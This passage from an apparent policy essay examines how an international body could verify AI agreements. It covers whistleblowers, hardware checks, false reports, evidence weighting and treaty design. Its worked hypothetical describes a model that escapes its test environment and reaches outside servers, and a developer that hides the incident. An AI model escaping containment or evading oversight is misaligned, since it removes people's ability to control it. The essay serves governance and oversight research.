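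Insiders can also fail to report. Baker and colleagues support whistleblower programs but rate the programs' effectiveness as unclear, because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A government could restrict a secret project to a small group that it had vetted and kept under surveillance, and automation could shrink the group further. In 2025 Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, but they expected AI to take over some of the work. They suggest training AI systems that do engineering work to report violations, but concede that people could remove that behavior.

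The best argument for insiders is that the technical alternatives are not ready. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centers compute, though they could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart estimate that whistleblower programs and interviews could be in place within a year. Baker and colleagues worry particularly about relying on security features inside AI chips. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. If the chips proved insecure, replacing four million of them could cost about $120 billion.

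Insiders can also answer broader questions. A power meter can help show how hard a group of chips is working, but not whether managers ignored a safety test. Scher and Thiergart think people could report on loosely worded safety commitments, which technical checks handle badly. Some forbidden research might need only a few scientists and ordinary computers, leaving little for a chip monitor to find.

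People could also expose attempts to defeat the hardware checks, because someone would have to design the flaw in the chip, tamper with the sensor or build the hidden data center. Baker and colleagues give the example of an undersea data center. Satellites might miss it, but few companies know how to build one, and their staff could report it.

Scher and colleagues rely heavily on a third kind of evidence, state intelligence. They doubt that an international body could build its own spy service, and they expect governments to watch one another anyway. Harack and colleagues think satellites and spying can help show in broad terms what a rival is doing, but are of limited use for learning what its computers are doing. These views are compatible if intelligence is used to find a building and other methods are used to establish what happens inside it. Scher and colleagues want whistleblowers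 partly because spies may not be able to enter places such as military facilities.

The dispute is therefore largely about timing and which rule a monitor has to check. For a limit on computing power, good hardware checks would probably be better than testimony once they exist. Until then, and for rules about research or safety practices, insiders have no obvious replacement. The UN board suggests starting with audit trails and self-reporting by developers while the hardware matures, but outside sources are supposed to provide a check on those self-reports.

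Baker and colleagues are more optimistic about combining methods. They describe six "largely independent" layers of verification, three technical and three based on people: whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence. Whistleblowing and interviews seem less independent than they suggest, because a government that can frighten employees out of reporting a violation can probably also coach them for an interview.

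The agreement among these proposals is also weaker support than it looks, because some of the same people worked on several of them. Aaron Scher co-wrote three and Miles Brundage two. Scher, Brundage, Baker, Harack and Trager also took part in the expert discussion behind the UN brief.

### Planted and mistaken reports

A rival's intelligence service could also use an anonymous channel for whistleblowers. A government could falsely report a secret project to get inspectors into a competitor's data center or to embarrass the competitor. It could also plant a true report, as some analysts suspect happened with Natanz.

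Scher and colleagues' draft includes several partial safeguards. The Council can ask questions before it proposes an inspection, and inspectors may pass on only information relevant to the agreement. If a state raises a concern about another state, the accused state must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Article X sets no penalty for a deliberate lie, although a liar would not qualify for protection.

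Baker and colleagues address false reports more directly. They suggest paying whistleblowers only when someone can independently confirm their allegations. This would discourage an employee from inventing a story for money, but it wouldn't deter an intelligence service, which would have no interest in the reward.

Their advice on ambiguous evidence is more useful against both kinds of false report. The monitor would first ask for clarification, then investigate the specific site or team more closely. If doubts remained, it could seek more intrusive access and, in an extreme case, demand that the developer switch off its chips during the investigation. A weak report would therefore do the accused little harm at first. They also mention partial penalties for repeated ambiguous violations, which are harder to defend because a state that had followed the rules might sometimes be penalized.

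A false report could do the most damage under the book's draft. Article XII allows a state to take "Protective Actions" when there is "credible evidence" that someone is building superintelligence in violation of the treaty. These actions include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware. They are meant as a last resort, and states must try other measures first except in emergencies, but the clause that authorizes them does not require a Council vote. A military strike should require stronger evidence than an inspection, yet the draft requires "credible information" for an inspection and "credible evidence" for a strike without explaining how much stronger the evidence for a strike must be.

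Technical checks can also raise false alarms. Baker and colleagues describe a method that estimates how much computing a data center could have done and compares this with what the developer declared. If an honest developer ran its chips less efficiently than the monitor assumed, it would appear to have left some computing out of its declaration. An employee could explain the discrepancy, or confirm that the developer was hiding something. Her account and the chip measurements could corroborate each other because they come from different sources, provided the monitor had not told her what the measurements showed.

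## Which parts of the inquiry design would work for AI

In this hypothetical case, an AI agreement is in force that covers containment failures, meaning incidents in which a model gets out of its test environment. Each member state must make its developers report a containment failure within three days and stop training the model until independent experts have reviewed the incident. An AI compliance body with the disability committee's inquiry powers monitors the agreement.

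An engineer at a frontier AI developer reports to the body that a model under test reached outside servers on March 3. Her managers recorded the failure in an internal log, told nobody outside the company and restarted training on March 5. A week later, a campaign group sends its own report. A contractor's technician at the company's data center has told the group that a large training job stopped on March 3 and restarted two days later, and the group has noticed that the company's latest safety document mentions no incident.

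The case is invented but plausible. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a report on California's SB 53, says that models have already gained unauthorized access to external databases and predicts that such incidents will become more frequent. The clear duty to stop and report is less realistic. Cotra points out that companies seldom make standardized safety claims that anyone could verify. An agreement would therefore have to create that duty before an outsider could report a breach of it.

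### Taking reports from anyone

The disability procedure would accept both reports. The engineer would not have to be a victim or go to a national court first, and she could leave out her name. The campaign group would have the same access, which the draft AI treaties do not clearly provide.

This openness should work for AI too, because people who know about a violation often work outside the developer's research teams. Baker and colleagues list data-center maintenance and security staff, chip and energy suppliers, and people in finance and procurement among those who might know about undeclared computing. A channel open only to the developer's own employees would have excluded the technician.

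The power to collect information without waiting for a report would also work for AI, and could help hide a source. If the body regularly asks every developer for incident records, a request to one developer does not reveal that an insider has talked. The agreement itself should grant this power, rather than leaving the body to rely on a rule it wrote for itself, as the disability committee does.

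The body could then treat the two reports as one case, as the Committee did with the second request about Spanish schools, so that the developer wouldn't have to answer two sets of questions. But in a merged file, one fact reported twice can look like two separate facts, so staff should record the source of each statement before combining the reports.

A developer would object that open intake invites sabotage. A rival company or a foreign intelligence service could submit a detailed account from an invented engineer and trigger an investigation that distracts the developer's best people and perhaps exposes its methods. With current AI models it could produce hundreds of such accounts in an afternoon, each with plausible names and dates.

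The objection is right about the workload, since eighteen part-time members could not sort through large numbers of invented reports. An AI body would need paid staff. How staff should sort reports is unsettled even in California, where Singer and colleagues list how to sort incident information among the early choices in carrying out SB 53.

The risk of sabotage through false reports is a weak argument for accepting reports only from governments. The most likely saboteur is a rival government, which could still file reports under that rule, while engineers could not. A better safeguard would be to limit what a report can achieve. In the disability procedure, a report leads only to a check and never gives the sender a right to an inspection. An AI body could also refuse to enter a developer's premises until it had some evidence that did not come from the accuser. A saboteur would then have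 to fabricate a second source as well as a witness.

### The reliability check in numbers

The Committee checks whether information is reliable before it contacts the state. The same order makes sense for AI, because developers then don't have to answer claims that are obviously made up. But the Committee has never explained how it weighs one report against another, and an AI body should. Simple probability, with numbers invented for illustration, can show what such an explanation might contain.

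The probability that the engineer's accusation is true depends on how likely the violation was before anyone reported it, and on how much more likely her report is if the accusation is true than if it is false. If 5 percent of developers in this position would conceal a containment failure and keep training, the odds before the report are 1 to 19. If the report is four times as likely when the accusation is true, the odds become 4 to 19, a probability of about 17 percent.

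| Evidence added | Multiply the odds by | New odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| The engineer's report | 4 | 4 to 19 | 17% |
| An independent report from the group | 4 | 16 to 19 | 46% |
| An authenticated log | 10 | 160 to 19 | 89% |

Even with both reports, the accusation is slightly more likely to be false than true. The reports are too weak to support a finding, but they are a good reason to ask for the log.

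The second multiplication is valid only if the group's information does not come from the engineer. If the technician had only seen her screenshot of the log, the group's report would repeat the same evidence and the probability would stay at 17 percent. The authenticated log would then raise it to 68 percent instead of 89. Anonymity makes it hard to check whether the sources are independent, because two anonymous senders may be the same person. Staff could use a secure inbox to ask each sender about details that the other did not mention.

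A log is authenticated if someone can confirm its date and content without trusting the person who sent it. One method uses a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. If anyone alters the file, its hash changes. Baker and colleagues suggest that a monitor could use hashes to check that a developer makes the same claims in different places. If the developer had to deposit a hash of its incident log every day, the body could later tell whether the engineer's copy was genuine.

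The result depends heavily on the prior. The same three pieces of evidence give 62 percent with a prior of 1 percent and 98 percent with a prior of 20 percent. Nobody knows the right prior, because nobody has counted concealed containment failures.

Sabotage would make the reports weaker evidence. The multiplier of four could arise if 40 percent of real violations led to a report like the engineer's and 10 percent of innocent developers attracted one. If saboteurs doubled the rate for innocent developers to 20 percent, the multiplier would fall to two, and her report would raise the probability of a violation to about 10 percent instead of 17. Open intake would still provide useful information, but the body would need more corroboration.

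The body should not publish "89 percent" as if it were a measurement. The arithmetic is useful because it makes staff write down what each item of evidence adds, whether two items share an origin, and how an innocent developer would explain them. It also shows that a bare denial changes the estimate little, since guilty and innocent developers would both issue one.

### "Grave" and "systematic" for a single catastrophic risk

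The information would next have to indicate grave or systematic violations. In the hypothetical case, the model reached some outside servers, the company closed the gap and training continued. Nobody has been hurt. The Committee judges gravity by scale, prevalence, nature and impact, and by those criteria this might look like a minor event.

The Committee's definition covers harm that is likely but has not happened, but it does not cover a small chance of disaster. If further training carried a 1 percent chance of killing a great many people, harm would be unlikely, yet hardly anyone would call the breach trivial.

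An AI agreement could instead call a violation grave if it seriously weakens a safeguard against mass harm, whether or not harm follows. Developers could fairly object that almost any lapse can be described as a step toward catastrophe, and there is no agreed way to settle such a dispute. Cotra calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" and thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over a period of months. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that even developers find many properties of their own models difficult to verify.

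A list of grave acts would therefore work better than a general test of risk. It might include concealing a containment failure, training past a required stop, and switching off monitoring during a dangerous test. Investigators would only have to establish what happened, because the states that wrote the list would already have decided how serious each act was. Lists go out of date, and Baker and colleagues warn that technical rules may not fully capture the policy goals behind them, so the parties would have to review the list often, perhaps every six months.

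"Systematic" needs less change, because the Committee's test requires organized conduct but not intent. For a developer, this could be a policy of recording escapes as routine software bugs. For a state, it could be a regulator that never asks to see incident logs. A single decision can also have an unusually wide effect in AI, because a developer runs many copies of one trained model, and a flaw caused by one shortcut in training would be in every copy.

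The "or" in "grave or systematic" is even more important for AI than for disability rights. The engineer knows about one dangerous event but cannot show a pattern. Another source might have three safety documents that omit incidents, but no evidence that any of the incidents was dangerous. If the agreement required violations to be both grave and systematic, the body would have to turn both sources away, and it might have to wait for a second escape before it could investigate the first.

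### Who has to answer

In the disability procedure, the Committee next writes to the government. In this case the accused is a company, and the Committee has no power over companies. But the Convention reaches private conduct indirectly, through states. Article 4 requires them to take appropriate measures against discrimination by "any person, organization or private enterprise", and the Mexican inquiry dealt with private institutions as well as public ones. An AI body could likewise ask the state whether it required developers to report containment failures, whether it knew about this one, and what it did in response.

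This approach fits treaty law, since states sign treaties and can compel companies on their own territory. It works badly if the government is slow, poorly informed or on the company's side. California's attorney general says he got little from OpenAI even with subpoenas. National supervisors may also lack independence. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report citing unnamed sources, staff at the US government's AI safety center are reporting informally to a White House office. The center is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. An international body that relied on the center for facts about American developers could not be sure how far politics had shaped those facts.

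A developer could also lie to a state that does everything the agreement requires. The body would then have to clear the state while the dangerous training continued.

Writing directly to the company would be faster and reach the people who have the logs. But a company that has not agreed to anything can ignore the letter. Governments could give it a reason to answer by making access to their markets depend on cooperation. Macron has argued for something similar with the Paris declaration, and *Treaty-Following AI*, an article on how AI agents could help states keep their agreements, suggests middle powers could set such conditions for AI agents.

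Access to computing power is another source of pressure on developers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which developers notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model. Cloud companies would check the notice before renting out large amounts of computing power. This could lead to a licensing system, and a developer that refused to answer questions might lose its license. However, a developer with its own data centers would be checking its own notice unless a government stepped in.

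Combining the two approaches seems best. Each state would pass a law requiring its developers to answer the body's questions, and the body would send those questions to the developer and the state on the same day. Its report would include separate findings on what the developer did and whether the state supervised it properly.

The body would also need to know whether the government was behind the company's violation. Baker and colleagues suggest looking at who reported whom. A host government should usually notice a breach on its territory before an international monitor does, so if it didn't report the breach, it may have been involved. This is moderate evidence at best. A government may stay silent because its regulator is incompetent, and a guilty one could report a minor company to protect a major one.

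### Hearing the accused without exposing the source

An accused developer should keep the right to reply before an inquiry opens, but the body should order it to preserve its records before describing the allegation. Otherwise, a developer that learned of an allegation about its incident log could delete the log. When the Committee told Spain about SOLCOM's allegations, the main evidence was a published law, which Spain could not destroy.

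Even a careful description could expose the engineer if it mentioned March 3 and few people had read the log. The body could instead ask the developer to report all containment failures since January, and all training on the affected models in the month after each failure. The developer would then have to account for March 3 without learning that anyone had mentioned it.

The body can stay this vague only until it prepares to publish a finding against the developer, because fairness requires that the developer first see enough of the evidence to challenge it. By then, investigators may have the log and no longer need the engineer's account. If they still need it, they should ask for her consent to disclose it, and drop her evidence if she refuses.

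A whistleblower would have reason to fear retaliation. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that 57 to 67 percent of the whistleblowers in its sample suffered it. The sample may overstate the usual risk, because people who report quietly and keep it secret seldom become case studies. But fear of retaliation discouraged more than 40 percent of the sample, and it probably stops other people from reporting at all.

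Retaliation is also hard to prove. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Secrecy would therefore protect the engineer better than a ban on retaliation would. An AI agreement could strengthen the ban by presuming that a dismissal soon after a report is retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise.

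The 30 case studies also support letting sources report anonymously through a lawyer, who could pass on the body's follow-up questions. The paper that presents them recommends paying sources a share of any fine, perhaps the 10 to 30 percent that two US financial regulators pay. A body with the disability committee's powers would have no fines to share, so any reward would have to come from national regulators that acted on its findings.

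### Records and access

In Britain and Hungary, the Committee could check allegations against official statistics. An AI compliance body could not do the same for training runs, because there is no comparable public record of them. The campaign group's only public evidence is that a safety document does not mention an incident.

An agreement could require developers to keep the missing records. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each developer log every job it runs on its AI chips. For a research job, the entry would include the owner, the type of chip, the time, and the code and data. The developer would publish a summary of its computing, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check it. Dean and Larsen designed the scheme to verify a slowdown in AI development, but investigators in the hypothetical case could also use the logs to find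 training jobs run on the model after March 3 and see who started them.

Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic version, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. For a developer with 500,000 chips, that would be 30,000 chips, which might be enough to hide a short period of training. Job logs would show that training had continued, but to show that the model had escaped, investigators would need security records or evidence from the owners of the servers it reached.

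Entry by consent would fail as well. Mexico took 19 months to agree to a visit, and the institutions were still there when the investigators arrived, but an AI developer could overwrite a log in minutes. States would therefore have to consent to access when they joined the agreement. Access could cover named records and interviews with staff at a neutral site, as Scher and Thiergart propose, and include a visit to the data center only if doubts remained.

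Outside reviews of AI developers currently depend on the developer's goodwill. Anthropic held a veto over the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, and a developer with something to hide might use such a veto. The reviewers expect different terms in future.

If a state refused access despite its promise, the body could count the refusal as weak evidence of a violation, since innocent developers also have secrets to protect. If guilty parties refused twice as often as innocent ones, a refusal would raise the probability of guilt in the example from 46 to 63 percent. That might justify stronger pressure, but not a finding of a grave violation.

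### Trade secrets and national security

Investigators could learn whether training had continued without access to the model's weights or the company's training methods. Baker and colleagues describe tests that reveal only whether a developer complied. For example, a program could search the job log for work on the model after March 3 and return yes or no.

The program could run under confidential computing, a chip feature that lets two parties run an agreed program on private data without revealing it to each other. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the organization OpenMined. The UN Scientific Advisory Board cautions that some states could probably defeat this protection. For the most sensitive work, the Board suggests neutral data centers that the parties would build and guard together.

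A yes-or-no test can't show how serious the escape was or whether managers understood it. People would have to read messages and incident reports, some of which might reveal research that competitors would value. Some of Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment were hard to describe without revealing what the company wanted to protect.

The disability committee keeps an inquiry confidential and then publishes a full report. An AI body could rarely publish that much. It could publish its conclusion, its standard of proof and a list of the findings that depend on secret evidence. It could also let a small panel of outside experts examine that evidence.

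The body would have trouble finding experts without conflicts of interest. Under rule 88, the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities can invite people with special competence to help with an inquiry, provided they promise confidentiality. An AI body would need such people constantly, and they often move between developers, governments and research groups. *Trust but Verify* has one contributor who now works for California's Office of Emergency Services, one who works for Anthropic and one who works for OpenAI. These moves aren't improper, but the body would have to exclude anyone with recent ties to the accused developer or its rivals. The disability committee's rules specify when a member can't take part in a state review or a complaint, but for inquiries they have only general guidelines on impartiality.

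National security is harder to accommodate, because a government may object to any outsider seeing the evidence. The disability procedure avoids this conflict by letting the state refuse a visit. An exemption for classified work would be just as damaging in AI, since a developer could avoid inspection by finding a military customer for the project. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better compromise. It lets a state hide unrelated secrets but expects it to help inspectors answer their question another way. In an AI inquiry, the state might conceal the model's purpose but still let the program search the job log.

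*Treaty-Following AI* offers a way to reduce the need for such monitoring. States would build their AI agents to refuse any action that violated a chosen treaty. But the article covers only agents that states deploy, so the proposal would not help with the private developer in this case.

### Speed and interim measures

The first three disability inquiries took 27 to 36 months from the request to the adoption of findings. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, puts the doubling time of AI time horizons at about 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. If the trend held, time horizons would double 7.5 to 10 times during an inquiry as long as those three, making them roughly 180 to 1,000 times longer by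 the end.

This comparison shows how out of date a finding would be but doesn't measure how much danger would have grown. METR's tasks are mostly software work, and the trend may change. The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, and the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The time horizons were much less certain. An error of 10 percent either way in the doubling time would give about 7 to 11 doublings, and the developer would probably have replaced the model long before the body reached a conclusion.

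Much of the delay in disability inquiries came from waiting for the next session. The Committee's rules offer some ways around this, since the chair can call a special session and a working group can help with the preliminary check. But its members are part-time and it is short of money. An AI body would need permanent staff and a small duty panel that could act on any day. Its timetable for the hypothetical case might look like this:

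| Days after the engineer's report | Step | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Order to preserve records | A specific claim that someone could check |
| 10 | Broad questions to the developer and the state | One credible report |
| 21 | Access to logs and interviews with staff | Support from an independent source |
| 30 | Temporary halt to training, if necessary | An authenticated record |
| 90 | Finding on whether the developer broke the rule | The standard of proof stated in the report |

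A ninety-day inquiry, which would take less than one doubling time, could settle whether training had continued after March 3. The body could take a year over the broader question of whether the state had supervised its developers properly without neglecting the immediate danger. Working faster would also cost more. Baker and colleagues estimate that checking declarations several times as often costs roughly that many times as much.

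The order to preserve records and the halt to training are interim measures, which apply before anyone has decided the case. The disability committee can request interim measures for individual complaints, but its inquiry rules do not mention them. An AI agreement would have to add them to the inquiry procedure and make them binding.

An order to preserve records would cost the developer little, even if the report was false. A halt to training could be very expensive, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge, and a saboteur would want to cause one.

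Weighing costs against benefits would not be enough to prevent abuse. Suppose a two-week halt costs $50 million and would prevent an expected $1 billion of harm if the accusation is true. The halt is worthwhile if the probability that the accusation is true is 5 percent, which is what the example assumed before anyone had reported anything. If the feared disaster is large enough, the same reasoning would justify stopping any developer on a rumor.

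A halt should therefore require an authenticated record, however large the feared harm. It should cover only the model in question and end after two weeks unless the panel renews it, and the developer should get a hearing within 72 hours. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, so halts are at least feasible. But both companies did so voluntarily, and a company would resist much harder if an outside order made it lose ground to a competitor.

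### The United States and China

Neither the United States nor China has joined the Optional Protocol, so neither accepts the disability inquiry procedure. China ratified the Convention itself in 2008. The United States signed it in 2009 but has never ratified it, and a Senate vote in December 2012 fell five votes short of the required two thirds. Most frontier AI developers are in these two countries, and the Committee's record provides no direct evidence that either government would let in investigators because of an outside report.

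China and the United States have a mixed record of accepting inquiries and inspections under other treaties. China rejected the inquiry procedure when it joined the torture convention, while the United States did not opt out. Both belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a state can't refuse a challenge inspection, though no state has ever requested one.

The United States and China might find an AI inquiry more attractive than a disability inquiry because each would learn about the other's projects. The American government gains little from an inspection of Chinese schools, but it would gain a great deal from reliable information about Chinese AI projects, and China has the same interest in American ones. The inquiry clause could be written to take effect only once both had accepted it, so that neither had to go first.

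An opt-out like the one in the disability protocol would do much more damage in AI. A state that opts out of disability inquiries mostly removes protection from its own residents, but a dangerous model could harm people anywhere, and a developer could move its training to a state that had opted out. An AI agreement should therefore require every member to keep the records, accept outside reports and answer the body's questions. If the parties had to compromise to bring in the United States and China, they could negotiate over how inspectors enter a site.

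If the engineer's employer were in a country outside the agreement, the body could still do part of the work. It could take her report, question the owners of the servers that the model reached, and seek records from any data centers the company had in member states. The draft by Scher and colleagues encourages, but does not require, parties to help detect dangerous AI activities in countries that have not joined. Member governments could also threaten to close their markets to the company. But they could not force it to hand over a log kept in its own country, and without that log, the two reports make the accusation 46 percent likely to be true.
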